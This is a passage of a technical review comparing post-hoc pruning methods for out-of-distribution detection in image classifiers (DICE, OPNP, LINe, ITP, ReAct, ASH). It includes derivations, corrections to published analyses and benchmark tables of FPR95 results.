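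They then estimate how much pruning lowers a logit by adding up sensitivity × absolute weight × activation for the pruned weights. The actual change is the sum of signed weight × activation. Pruning a negative weight raises the logit, but their formula counts it as a reduction. Chen and colleagues report that their pruning increased the scores of both ID and OOD images, so the deleted contributions must on balance have been negative for the classes that dominated the score, whereas the formula treats them all as positive.

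Their argument also depends on the pruned weights being more sensitive on OOD images than on ID images. They check this only with a plot, where the average sensitivity is 0.00024 on OOD images and 0.00018 on ID images. The plotted weights are described in the text as the pruned weights but in the caption as the 20% most sensitive weights on ID data, so it isn't clear that the plot tests the claim. Selection alone would also probably produce some difference in this direction. Weights chosen for having the lowest average sensitivity on one set of images will tend to have higher averages on almost any other set, including new photographs of the training classes. Chen and colleagues list the lack of a theoretical guarantee as their main limitation.

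The argument in *ITP* handles signs correctly. Xu and Yang assume that, for a given class, the deleted contributions sum to more on an OOD image than on an ID image:

$$\sum_{i\ \mathrm{deleted}} W_{ic}h_i(x_{\mathrm{OOD}}) > \sum_{i\ \mathrm{deleted}} W_{ic}h_i(x_{\mathrm{ID}})$$

If this holds, deletion widens the gap for that logit even when both sums are negative, because the ID logit rises by more. Xu and Yang infer the inequality from how they select the weights, and support it with plots of the score distributions for two OOD sets, iNaturalist and Textures. The assumption is reasonable, but they don't prove it.

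Sun and Li's reversed mask is a better test of the inequality, although they didn't present it as one. If the inequality holds, a detector that keeps only the lowest contributions should give OOD images higher scores than ID images, and its FPR95 should exceed 95%, the value for an uninformative score. The FPR95 was 99.70% on CIFAR-100, as expected, but 91.87% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than an uninformative score. The inequality may therefore not hold for the CIFAR-10 network, or may hold only for some of the OOD sets.

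Xu and Yang also found that some of the weights DICE keeps can harm detection. In their CIFAR-10 network, some weights that matter for recognising airplanes contributed abnormally large amounts on OOD images. Removing only such outlying contributions, image by image, gave an FPR95 of 19.16% on CIFAR-10, compared with 21.29% for removing only the weak weights. On ImageNet, removing the weak weights worked better, with an FPR95 of 33.96% compared with 51.38%. So noise from unimportant weights seems to be the bigger problem on ImageNet, whereas on CIFAR-10 the important weights seem to harm detection at least as much.

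### One useful feature and many weak ones

In *Average of Pruning*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built a mathematical model in which extra features improve classification but can harm OOD detection. They used it to motivate training sparse networks, but the model also applies to deleting weights after training.

The model has two equally common ID classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each image has $d+1$ features with independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For an ID image, the first feature has mean $y$, and the remaining $d$ features are weak, each with mean $y\eta$ for a small $\eta$. OOD images also come in two equally common types, $q = \pm 1$. Their first feature has mean 0, and their weak features each have mean $q\eta$. Only the first feature distinguishes ID from OOD images, because the weak features have the same distribution in both.

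The best possible classifier weights each feature by its mean and takes the sign of the sum:

$$f(x) = x_1 + \eta\sum_{i=2}^{d+1}x_i$$

For an ID image with $y=+1$, the first feature contributes 1 to the mean of $f$ and each shared feature contributes $\eta^2$, for a total of $1+d\eta^2$. The variance is $\sigma^2(1+d\eta^2)$. A mistake occurs when $f$ falls below zero, so with $\Phi$ as the cumulative normal distribution, the classification risk is

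$$R_{\mathrm{ID}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}{\sigma}\right)$$

An OOD image with $q=+1$ has the same variance but a mean of only $d\eta^2$. The detector accepts an image when $|f(x)|$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, so the OOD risk, the share of OOD images it accepts, is

$$R_{\mathrm{OOD}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\eta^2-\tau}{\sigma\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right) + \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d\eta^2+\tau}{\sigma\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}}\right)$$

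Cheng and colleagues set $\sigma=1$ and $\eta=0.01$. With no shared features, the classifier misclassifies 15.9% of ID images. With 50,000 shared features, $d\eta^2=5$ and the error drops to 0.7%. The gap between the ID and OOD means is 1 in both cases, but the standard deviation grows from 1 to 2.45, so the gap shrinks from 1 standard deviation to 0.41. The shared features, each nearly useless alone, make the classifier far more accurate but make the one signal that identifies OOD images much harder to detect.

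They conclude that the OOD risk rises sharply with $d$, but they hold the threshold fixed while the outputs grow. A larger $d$ then makes the detector accept more images of every kind. FPR95 and AUROC avoid this problem, and both follow from the same distributions:

| Shared features | Classification error | ID accepted at $\tau=1$ | OOD accepted at $\tau=1$ | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
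| 0 | 15.9% | 52.3% | 31.7% | 91.8% | 63.5% |
| 10,000 | 7.9% | 77.7% | 57.9% | 89.5% | 66.6% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 98.2% | 95.6% | 89.3% | 61.3% |

At a fixed threshold of 1, the detector accepts three times as many OOD images with 50,000 shared features as with none. But when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, FPR95 improves slightly, from 91.8% to 89.3%. AUROC rises and then falls.

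The shared features help at first because the detector uses the size of $f$ and ignores its sign. Without them, many ID outputs land near zero, where they look like OOD outputs. The shared features push ID outputs away from zero, but in large numbers they do the same for OOD outputs and add noise. With 500,000 of them, AUROC would be only 54%.

The best classifier's weight on each feature doesn't depend on how many other features there are, so reducing $d$ is the same as deleting weights from a finished layer. In this model, deleting 40,000 of 50,000 shared features would raise AUROC by about 5 points, and deleting the remaining 10,000 would lose more than half of that gain. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues trained networks of different widths, test accuracy rose steadily with width, while AUROC rose and then fell. *One Model, Many Behaviors*, which compares 21 post hoc detectors on 54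 versions of ResNet-50, also contradicts the common assumption that a more accurate classifier is a better detector.

Cheng and colleagues then show that a sparsity penalty can remove the shared features. LASSO fits a linear model while charging a penalty $\alpha$ for each unit of absolute weight. With $\sigma=1$, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac12\left(w^\top x-y\right)^2\right]+\alpha\sum_i|w_i|$$

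Let $\mu=(1,\eta,\ldots,\eta)$ be the vector of feature means for $y=+1$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]w = \mu-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. Cheng and colleagues replace $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ with the identity matrix and obtain

$$w_1=(1-\alpha)_+,\qquad w_i=(\eta-\alpha)_+ \quad\text{for } i\ge 2$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ turns negative values into zero. Once $\alpha$ reaches $\eta=0.01$, every shared feature has a weight of zero and the useful feature keeps almost all of its weight.

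The replacement isn't quite right because the features have non-zero means within each class, which makes $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ equal to $I+\mu\mu^\top$. The corrected weights are $(c-\alpha)_+$ and $(c\eta-\alpha)_+$, with $c=1-\mu^\top w$. The shared features' weights reach zero at $\alpha=\eta/(2-\eta)$, or about 0.005, half the published value. The qualitative result still holds, but removing all the shared features brings the classification error back to 15.9% unless a separate, unpruned layer classifies the inputs, as in DICE.

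DICE would correctly rank the useful feature above the shared ones here, because a shared feature contributes on average 0.0001 to the output for its own class and the useful feature contributes 1. But the model has only positive weights, so it can't explain the benefit of deleting negative weights, which seem to matter most in the real networks.

The model also assumes that the classifier uses the true feature means. *Double Descent Meets Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ben Ammar, Brellmann and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear classifier that learns its weights from a limited number of noisy examples. Its OOD risk measures how far the classifier's outputs are from ideal ones, which are confident on ID images and close to 50% on OOD images. The paper proves bounds in which both the ordinary risk and the OOD risk peak when the number of parameters equals the number of training examples.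 Beyond that point, adding parameters lowers the risk again, a pattern called double descent.

They found the same pattern in experiments with convolutional networks and transformers, where the largest models were not consistently the best detectors. This complicates the claim by Sun and Li and by Cheng and colleagues that having too many parameters harms OOD detection, since a somewhat smaller network could be closer to the peak and do worse. However, the theorem doesn't directly apply to DICE, because it covers models whose weights are refit for each choice of features, whereas DICE keeps the remaining weights at their trained values.

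## Other rules for choosing weights and neurons

DICE ranks weights by their average contribution over the training images and uses the same mask for every input. Among later methods, OPNP and LINe, both from 2023, use other rankings and delete neurons as well as single weights, while ITP adds a second mask that it calculates separately for each image.

### OPNP: deleting both ends of the ranking

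Chen and colleagues call their method OPNP, short for Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning. It ranks weights by sensitivity, the average gradient size introduced earlier. Over $n$ training images, the weight from unit $i$ to class $c$ has the sensitivity

$$G_{ic} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial S(x_k)}{\partial W_{ic}}\right| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}p_c(x_k)\,|h_i(x_k)|$$

where $p_c$ is the softmax probability of class $c$. DICE deletes weights only from the bottom of its ranking, but OPNP deletes them from both ends:

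$$\overline{W}_{ic} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } G_{ic} < \Omega_{\min} \text{ or } G_{ic} > \Omega_{\max} \\ W_{ic} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The two thresholds are percentiles. Deleting the most sensitive 1%, for example, removes 20,480 of the 2,048,000 weights in ResNet-50's last layer.

A neuron's sensitivity is the average sensitivity of its outgoing weights. In the last layer this has a simpler form. The softmax probabilities sum to one, so adding up the sensitivities over all $C$ classes leaves only the activation:

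$$O_i = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}G_{ic} = \frac{1}{C}\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}|h_i(x_k)|$$

OPNP therefore ranks neurons by their average activation, regardless of their outgoing weights. Chen and colleagues used backpropagation, but neither ranking requires it, because a forward pass already gives the probabilities and activations.

They tested weight pruning and neuron pruning separately and together on ImageNet with ResNet-50. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

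| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 |
| DICE | 25.63 | 35.15 | 46.49 | 31.72 | 34.75 |
| OPNP, weights only | 23.58 | 30.40 | 40.76 | 41.27 | 34.00 |
| OPNP, neurons only | 18.56 | 26.67 | 32.69 | 38.56 | 29.12 |
| OPNP, both | 18.89 | 18.50 | 30.14 | 36.17 | 25.93 |

Pruning weights by sensitivity gives nearly the same average as DICE, although it does much worse on Textures. Pruning neurons works better, and combining both works best. Nearly two thirds of the gain from adding weight pruning to neuron pruning comes from SUN.

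The success of neuron pruning in OPNP is surprising, because Sun and Li had reduced detection on ImageNet to chance by deleting weak neurons. They deleted the units with the smallest outgoing weights, whereas most of OPNP's gain comes from deleting the most sensitive units, which are the most active ones. In one series of tests, Chen and colleagues removed the most sensitive 30%. Units that are active on most training images may respond to features that many other images share, so they could raise the scores of OOD images as well. These experiments did not test that explanation directly.

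The most sensitive weights matter a great deal for classification. This is how accurately ResNet-50 classifies ImageNet's test images when it uses the pruned layer:

| Weights deleted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76.13 |
| Most sensitive 0.1% | 75.14 |
| Most sensitive 0.3% | 74.72 |
| Most sensitive 1% | 71.60 |
| Most sensitive 5% | 56.37 |
| Least sensitive 10% | 75.88 |
| Least sensitive 40% | 75.06 |

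Deleting the top 1% of weights lowers accuracy by 4.53 points, while deleting the bottom 40% lowers it by only 1.07. As with DICE, a system can avoid this loss by keeping the original layer for classification.

Chen and colleagues justify deleting the most sensitive weights by citing research on flatness. A network tends to generalise better if small changes to its weights barely change its output, and removing the most sensitive weights makes the output flatter in this sense. However, the pruned layer is less accurate on new images of the familiar classes, which counts against this explanation. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that deleting too many sensitive weights makes ID and OOD images harder to separate. They recommend deleting the most sensitive 0.5% to 3% of weights and the least sensitive 10% to 30%.

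On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, adding neuron pruning to weight pruning did not help. Weight pruning alone lowered the average FPR95 from 32.09% to 24.49%, neuron pruning alone lowered it to 26.20%, and using both lowered it to 25.19%. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because the transformer has only 768 final features, compared with ResNet-50's 2,048, and because those features don't come from a ReLU. Either reason could be right, but the experiment can't separate them because it changes both at once.

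On SUN, pruning the last layer of ResNet-50 lowered FPR95 to 18.50%, compared with 37.06% for pruning the fourth convolutional block and 54.98% for the first. A single threshold for the whole network gave 39.74%. Sensitivities in the last layer are less than a tenth of those in the early layers, so a shared threshold selects weights mostly by layer. Pruning the same share of every layer avoids this problem but did no better, at 40.48%.

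Ranking weights by sensitivity takes little data. When Chen and colleagues estimated the sensitivities from 1% of the training images instead of all of them, FPR95 rose by only about two points on SUN and one and a half on Places.

### LINe: a mask for each predicted class

*LINe* (Leveraging Important Neurons; Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) prunes units and weights according to the class that the unpruned network predicts. If the network labels an image a dog, the method keeps the units and weights that matter for recognising dogs.

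To measure importance, they use the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in the output from adding that unit, taken over the possible combinations of the other units. With thousands of units, nobody can try every combination. *Neuron Shapley* (2020) reports that ordinary random sampling took on the order of 100,000 samples to value the filters of a small image network, and that a more efficient algorithm needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. Ahn and colleagues instead use an approximation based on the gradient of the output for class $l$:

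$$s_i^l(x) = \left|f_l(x) - f_l(x;\,h_i \leftarrow 0)\right| \approx \left|h_i\,\frac{\partial f_l}{\partial h_i}\right|$$

For a logit in the last layer, this isn't an approximation at all. In the first worked example, the cat logit was 4.5 − 0.5 + 2. Adding unit 1 always raises it by 4.5, whichever other units are already present, so 4.5 is the unit's exact Shapley value. It is also the contribution that DICE uses. LINe's measure of importance is then the absolute value of the contribution, averaged over the $n_l$ training images of one class:

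$$A_{il} = \frac{1}{n_l}\sum_{x \in \text{class } l}\left|W_{il}\,h_i(x)\right|$$

Ahn and colleagues also tried a second approximation that took almost 11 times as long. It ranked the top neurons in the same order and gave identical detection results on all three ID datasets, as expected if the simpler formula is already exact.

LINe differs from DICE less in theory than in two practical choices. It averages contributions over one class at a time and ignores their sign. In the four-unit classifier used to explain DICE, the contributions to class A were 2, −0.4, 0.5 and −0.3. If these are also the averages for images of class A, LINe would delete unit 4 first because 0.3 is the smallest absolute value, whereas DICE would first delete unit 2's weight because that weight lowers the logit most.

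For a new image, the procedure is:

1. Classify the image with the unpruned network to get the predicted class $l$.
2. Cap every activation at a threshold $\delta$.
3. Set the units with the lowest $A_{il}$ for that class to zero.
4. Delete the weights to any class $j$ for which $A_{il}W_{ij}$ is lowest.
5. Compute the energy score from the resulting logits.

In one formula, with $m^l$ as the neuron mask and $M^l$ as the weight mask for class $l$, the logits are

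$$f^{\mathrm{LINe}}(x) = (W \odot M^l)^\top\left(m^l \odot \min(h(x),\delta)\right) + b$$

Because $A_{il}$ is never negative, step 4 deletes negative weights before positive ones, as DICE does. The neuron mask in step 3 does not remove negative weights first.

Step 2 is the clipping that ReAct introduced, but Ahn and colleagues interpret it differently. They found that ImageNet photographs activate most of ResNet-50's final units, while images from Textures and iNaturalist activate fewer. A few very strong activations can make up for many missing ones unless they are capped. With a cap of 0.8, a unit at 5 counts no more than a unit at 0.8, so the score depends more on how many relevant units are active.

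Their ablation on ImageNet separates the parts:

| Clipping | Neuron mask | Weight mask | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 58.41 |
| Yes | No | No | 35.40 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 44.88 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 26.88 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 23.19 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 20.70 |

Clipping helps more than pruning, lowering FPR95 by 23 points on its own, while the two masks together lower it by 13.5. Without clipping, LINe's masks do worse than DICE, which had an FPR95 of 34.75%, so the "Shapley" ranking isn't clearly a better guide to which weights to delete. This comparison is somewhat unfair to LINe, though, because its pruning levels suit the version with clipping.

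Ahn and colleagues instead cite the comparison between clipping plus LINe's weight mask, which had an FPR95 of 23.19%, and DICE plus ReAct, which had 27.25%. They attribute the difference to measuring contributions separately for each class. This may explain part of it, but the two methods also delete different shares of the weights.

LINe's best setting on ImageNet deletes only 10% of the neurons and 10% of the weights for each class. DICE also got most of its gain from the first 10%, but LINe's result is more sensitive to the pruning levels. Among the 25 combinations that Ahn and colleagues tried, the best gave 20.70%, the second best 24.36%, and the median 26.75%. Leaving out the neuron mask gave 23.19%, which is better than 24 of the 25 combinations. Since the search used the OOD test sets, the 20.70% figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

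On CIFAR-10 the best levels were 90% for both masks, but the choice made little difference, as all 25 combinations gave an FPR95 between 14.7% and 15.8%. Ahn and colleagues attribute the 90% levels to overlap between classes. Of the units that ranked in the top 10% for a class, 23% on CIFAR-10 did so for more than 30% of the classes, compared with 0.15% on ImageNet. They infer from this that the CIFAR-10 network has more capacity than it needs, so more of it can be pruned.

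### Masks from the classifier's weights alone

The methods described so far all pass training images through the network to decide what to delete. Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2023) instead build their mask using only the last layer's weights, in *Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. This Sun is not the co-author of DICE.

One method ranks the units for each class $c$ by their weight to that class, $W_{ic}$, and records the $k$ units with the largest weights in a mask $m_c$. When the network predicts class $c$ for an image, the method sets the units outside the mask to zero and clips the rest. In the four-unit classifier, a mask that keeps three units for class A would set unit 2 to zero because its weight, −0.8, is the lowest.

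The rule works because weights and activations are correlated on ID images. Sun and colleagues sorted the units by their weight to a class and found that the average activation on images of that class decreased roughly as the weights did. This pattern did not hold for photographs of house numbers that the network had assigned to the same class.

Sun and colleagues argue that an OOD image may receive the wrong label partly because it strongly activates units that the mask removes. This can't be right for units with negative weights to the predicted class, since activating them makes that prediction less likely. On ImageNet, they delete the lowest 30% of units for each class. If about half of the weights are negative, all of these units have negative weights, so deleting them can only raise the predicted class's logit, on both ID and OOD images. The mask must therefore help either by raising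 that logit more on ID images or by lowering the logits of other classes.

Their full method also multiplies the logits by the cosine similarity between the image's features and the average features $v_c$ of the predicted class:

$$\hat f(x) = \cos\left(h(x),v_c\right)\left[W^\top \min\left(m_c \odot h(x),\lambda\right) + b\right]$$

The similarity is lower for images that look unlike the class, so their scores shrink. Computing $v_c$ requires training images, so only the mask can be computed without training data. The table gives the average FPR95 for each combination of parts.

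| Parts used | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (energy) | 68.54 | 58.41 |
| Clipping | 65.37 | 31.43 |
| Clipping + mask | 36.74 | 26.33 |
| Clipping + similarity | 48.42 | 23.10 |
| Mask + similarity | 40.34 | 32.51 |
| All three | 30.06 | 19.62 |

With clipping, the weight-based mask reaches 26.33% on ImageNet, and LINe's neuron mask reached 26.88%. Both methods delete features according to the predicted class, but LINe ranks them using 1.28 million training images, while the other mask uses only the weights. Knowing how active each unit usually is therefore seems to add little to this kind of mask. On CIFAR-100, clipping plus the weight-based mask comes within about a point of the complete LINe method, which Sun and colleagues measured at 35.67%.

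LINe's masks as a whole may still be better on ImageNet. When Sun and colleagues added the similarity factor to LINe, FPR95 fell from 20.70% to 17.84%, below the 19.62% they got with their own method.

The benefits depended on the network. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the plain energy score had an FPR95 of 33.29%. DICE raised it to 34.76% and LINe to 36.57%, while Sun and colleagues' full method lowered it to 30.92%. With ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the energy score had an FPR95 of 30.09%. Their method lowered it only slightly, to 28.89%, and LINe raised it to 32.68%.

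Sun and colleagues report an FPR95 of 87.17% for DICE on ViT-B/16, but Chen and colleagues report 28.40% on the same architecture and the same four OOD sets. The two groups' results for the energy score differ by only two points, so their networks can't be very different. Different sparsity levels could explain the discrepancy, but neither group reports the level it used. Until someone resolves it, DICE's results on this transformer are poor evidence for any explanation of why pruning works.

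### ITP: a second mask for each image

Xu and Yang add a mask that depends on the individual image. ITP, which stands for Instance-aware Test Pruning, starts from the mean and spread of every contribution. For the weight from unit $i$ to class $j$, it takes only the $n_j$ training images of class $j$ and computes

$$\mu_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x \in \text{class } j}W_{ij}h_i(x), \qquad \sigma_{ij}^2 = \frac{1}{n_j-1}\sum_{x \in \text{class } j}\left(W_{ij}h_i(x)-\mu_{ij}\right)^2$$

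A fixed mask deletes the lowest $p$ percent of the means. It differs from DICE only in that DICE averages over images of every class. On its own, this change makes little difference on ImageNet, where the fixed mask has an FPR95 of 33.96% compared with DICE's 34.75%, or on CIFAR-10, where it has 21.29% compared with 20.83%. On CIFAR-100, the fixed mask is almost four points worse.

The second mask applies a statistical test to each remaining weight when a new image arrives. It deletes the weight for that image if the contribution is more than $\lambda$ standard deviations above its mean:

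$$\frac{W_{ij}h_i(x)-\mu_{ij}}{\sigma_{ij}} > \lambda$$

If a unit's weight to the class "airplane" is 0.5 and its activations on five training photos of airplanes are 1.0, 1.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, its contributions are 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.6 and their standard deviation is 0.158. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the value Xu and Yang use for ImageNet, the limit is 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.158 = 0.84.

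A new image with an activation of 1.6 gives a contribution of 0.8, which is 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so the weight stays. An image with an activation of 2.2 gives a contribution of 1.1, which is 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so ITP deletes the weight and the airplane logit falls by 1.1. Clipping would have reduced the contribution to the limit, but ITP removes it entirely, so the logit ends up lower than if the contribution had stayed just below the limit.

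The test mostly affects positive weights, which tend to raise logits. After a ReLU, a negative weight contributes at most zero, so its contribution can be unusually high only when the unit's activation is near zero, and deleting the weight then changes almost nothing. The fixed mask, by contrast, starts by deleting negative weights, which tend to lower logits.

Xu and Yang measured each mask separately:

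| Masks used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26.55 | 68.45 | 58.41 |
| Fixed mask only | 21.29 | 53.60 | 33.96 |
| Per-input mask only | 19.16 | 53.73 | 51.38 |
| Both | 16.96 | 35.03 | 22.51 |

On ImageNet, the per-input mask lowers FPR95 by only 7 points when used alone, but by another 11.5 when added to the fixed mask. Xu and Yang suggest that noise from ResNet-50's 2,048 features interferes with the test until the fixed mask has removed much of it. The combined gain is also larger than the sum of the separate gains on CIFAR-100, but smaller than the sum on CIFAR-10.

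Performance depends on the threshold $\lambda$. If contributions followed a normal distribution, about 7% of them would be more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean even on images of the right class, and 31% would be more than 0.5 above it. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a fixed mask of 10%, ImageNet's FPR95 rises to 73.19%, worse than with no pruning. With $\lambda = 5$, contributions rarely exceed the threshold, and the result is close to that of the fixed mask alone. Contributions can't be exactly normal after a ReLU, because many of them are zero. Xu and Yang's plots of roughly normal distributions use activations from before the ReLU.

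ITP also improves other scores, but by very different amounts. On ImageNet it lowers the FPR95 of the largest logit from 58.05% to 26.43%, nearly as large a drop as for energy, but it lowers that of MSP only from 66.95% to 62.44%. MSP depends on differences between logits, so it does not change when pruning shifts all of an image's logits by the same amount.

### Why important weights can mislead

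Every ranking that keeps the largest average contributions is based on the assumption that a weight useful for recognising a class is also useful for detecting OOD images. This assumption can be wrong because a large contribution can raise the logit of any image that activates the unit, whether or not the rest of the image fits the class.

Suppose the airplane logit depends on ten units, whose contributions each have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.158, as before. A typical airplane photo activates all ten and gets a logit of 6. A photo of a kite against a blue sky activates only four, but each contributes 1.5, so its logit is also 6. DICE would keep all ten weights because their average contributions are high, so both logits would stay at 6 and wouldn't distinguish the images. ITP would delete all four of the kite's contributions because each is 5.7 standard deviations above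 the mean, reducing its logit to 0. Clipping the contributions at 0.84 would instead reduce it to about 3.4.

Deleting the four weights for every image would be a poor alternative, because it would also remove them for genuine airplane photos. The per-input test affects those photos much less. Under a normal distribution with $\lambda = 1.5$, it would reduce their logit by about a tenth on average.

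The airplane weights in Xu and Yang's CIFAR-10 network, described earlier, behave like this. Such weights would also explain why OPNP benefits from deleting the most sensitive weights even though accuracy falls. But OPNP has to delete them for all images, which may be why it can remove only a few percent before detection gets worse.

Sun and Li took a logit's dependence on a few units as a reason to discard the rest. In a 2026 paper, Xu and Yang treat that dependence as a weakness, because an OOD image then has to activate only a few units to look in-distribution. Instead of pruning a finished classifier, they cap each contribution during training so that the network has to spread its decisions over more weights. The two views are compatible to some extent, since weak weights can add noise while strong ones respond to OOD images. But they lead to opposite recommendations for a new network,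 and masking weights in a trained network can't spread its decisions over more of them.

### The original results compared

The published averages are hard to compare because some methods include clipping and others don't, so the next table separates the two cases. All figures are FPR95 in percent, with ResNet-50 for ImageNet and DenseNet-101 for CIFAR. The CIFAR figures for OPNP come from Xu and Yang's own runs.

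| Method | ImageNet | ImageNet, clipped | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, clipped | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 58.41 | 31.43 | 26.55 | 26.45 | 68.45 | 62.27 |
| DICE | 34.75 | 27.25 | 20.83 | 16.48 | 49.72 | 49.57 |
| OPNP | 25.93 | 23.12 | 22.07 | 18.46 | 51.79 | 42.98 |
| LINe | 44.88 | 20.70 | – | 14.71 | – | 35.67 |
| ITP | 22.51 | 20.39 | 16.72 | 14.50 | 35.03 | 30.13 |

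Clipping makes the choice of rule less important on ImageNet. The pruning methods differ by 22 points without clipping and by 7 points with it. ITP gains about two points from clipping, presumably because its per-input mask already removes many of the contributions that clipping would reduce. With clipping, ITP leads LINe by 0.3 points, which is too little to mean much when both results come from a single pretrained network. On CIFAR-100, its lead is 5.5 points.

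Without clipping, OPNP loses its advantage over DICE on both CIFAR datasets. With clipping, it is still ahead on CIFAR-100 but not on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues had reported better results with a ResNet-50, where OPNP lowered FPR95 from 9.14% to 6.61% on CIFAR-10 and from 29.13% to 24.67% on CIFAR-100, but they didn't include DICE in those tests. The choice of network clearly matters. The settings might too, since OPNP has four thresholds, which Chen and colleagues tuned on held-out OOD images.

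The averages hide different strengths. Without clipping, ITP's FPR95 on Textures is 17.06%, less than half of OPNP's 36.17%, but on SUN's photographs of scenes OPNP does better, at 18.50% compared with 25.82%. Another collection of scenes, Places365, is difficult for all of these methods when the network is a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR:

| Method | CIFAR-10 as ID | CIFAR-100 as ID |
|---|---|---|
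| Energy | 39.40 | 79.20 |
| DICE | 48.59 | 79.58 |
| OPNP | 41.02 | 80.21 |
| LINe | 43.78 | 88.50 |
| ITP | 45.75 | 82.39 |

Selecting weights more carefully has improved the averages since DICE, but on both datasets every one of these pruning rules still accepts more Places365 images than the unpruned energy score does.

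## Pruning activations instead of weights

ITP deletes weights separately for each image. Another group of methods keeps every weight and edits each image's penultimate-layer activations instead. These edits usually depend only on the size of each activation, not on which classes the unit supports.

### Capping large activations

*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021), the source of LINe's clipping step, lowers every activation above a limit $c$ to $c$. This isn't strictly pruning, because no activation becomes zero, but the later methods build on it. ReAct started from the observation that in ResNet-50, the average activation is nearly the same for every unit on ImageNet photographs but varies much more between units on OOD images, with a few sharp peaks that can produce a high logit on their own.

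A simple model explains why a cap would affect OOD images more. Suppose that a unit's value before the ReLU is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $d=(c-\mu)/\sigma$, and with $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ as the standard normal density and cumulative distribution, the cap lowers the average activation by

$$\sigma\,\varphi(d) - (c-\mu)\left[1-\Phi(d)\right]$$

If $\mu=0.4$ and $c=1$, the average falls by 0.03 when $\sigma=0.5$ and by 0.17 when $\sigma=1$. The OOD activations in Sun and colleagues' analysis are also skewed towards high values, which adds to the effect.

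They set $c$ at a percentile of the ID activations, which they chose using images of random noise. These are the ImageNet results for several percentiles:

| ID activations below the cap | Cap | FPR95 | Accuracy with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (no cap) | – | 58.41 | 75.08 |
| 99% | 2.25 | 44.57 | 75.12 |
| 95% | 1.50 | 35.39 | 74.76 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 31.43 | 73.75 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 41.51 | 71.93 |
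| 65% | 0.50 | 74.62 | 67.14 |

Capping only 1% of ID activations provides half of the best improvement. A cap of 0.50 makes detection worse than no cap, presumably because it removes too much of what distinguishes ID images. Classifying accepted images with the unedited features avoids the loss of accuracy.

### The three forms of ASH

ASH (activation shaping) starts from the other end and removes the small activations. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set the lowest $p$ percent of each image's activations to zero. The threshold comes from the image itself, so the method needs no training data. Let $Q$ be the sum of all the activations before pruning, $Q_p$ the sum of the survivors, and $n$ the number of survivors. The three forms differ in what happens to the survivors:

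- ASH-P leaves them unchanged.
- ASH-B sets each of them to $Q/n$.
- ASH-S multiplies each of them by $e^{Q/Q_p}$.

If an image has the six activations (5, 0.5, 0, 3, 2, 1.5) and pruning keeps the largest two, the activations sum to $Q=12$ before pruning and $Q_p=8$ after, with $n=2$ remaining. ASH-B sets both remaining activations to $Q/n=6$, while ASH-S multiplies them by $e^{Q/Q_p}=e^{1.5}\approx4.48$.

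| Method | Activations | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 0.5, 0, 3, 2, 1.5) | 12 |
| ReAct with a cap of 2.5 | (2.5, 0.5, 0, 2.5, 2, 1.5) | 9 |
| ASH-P | (5, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0) | 8 |
| ASH-B | (6, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0) | 12 |
| ASH-S | (22.4, 0, 0, 13.4, 0, 0) | 35.9 |

The next table gives the average FPR95 on the older test suites, with ResNet-50 for ImageNet and DenseNet-101 for CIFAR.

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
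|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.41 | 26.55 | 68.45 |
| ASH-P | 50.32 | 23.45 | 64.53 |
| ASH-B | 22.73 | 20.23 | 48.73 |
| ASH-S | 22.80 | 15.05 | 41.40 |

Pruning alone helps on all three datasets, but on ImageNet it provides less than a quarter of the improvement from ASH-S, so most of the gain there depends on rescaling the remaining activations. The exponential also matters, because multiplying these activations by $Q/Q_p$ itself, which restores the original total, raises FPR95 to 36.72%.

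Another experiment suggests that the choice of which activations to keep also carries information. Djurisic and colleagues replaced the remaining activations with random numbers between 0 and 10, so that the score depended only on which units were kept. When they pruned 65% of the activations, FPR95 was 45.37%, still well below the energy score's 58.41%. When they pruned 90%, it was 59.35%, slightly worse than the energy score.

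ASH-S needs a separate threshold for each image. With 90% pruning, using one threshold for all images raises the FPR95 from 22.80% to 54.74%. This is probably because an image with generally strong activations keeps more of them under a fixed threshold, which brings $Q/Q_p$ closer to 1 and reduces the scaling.

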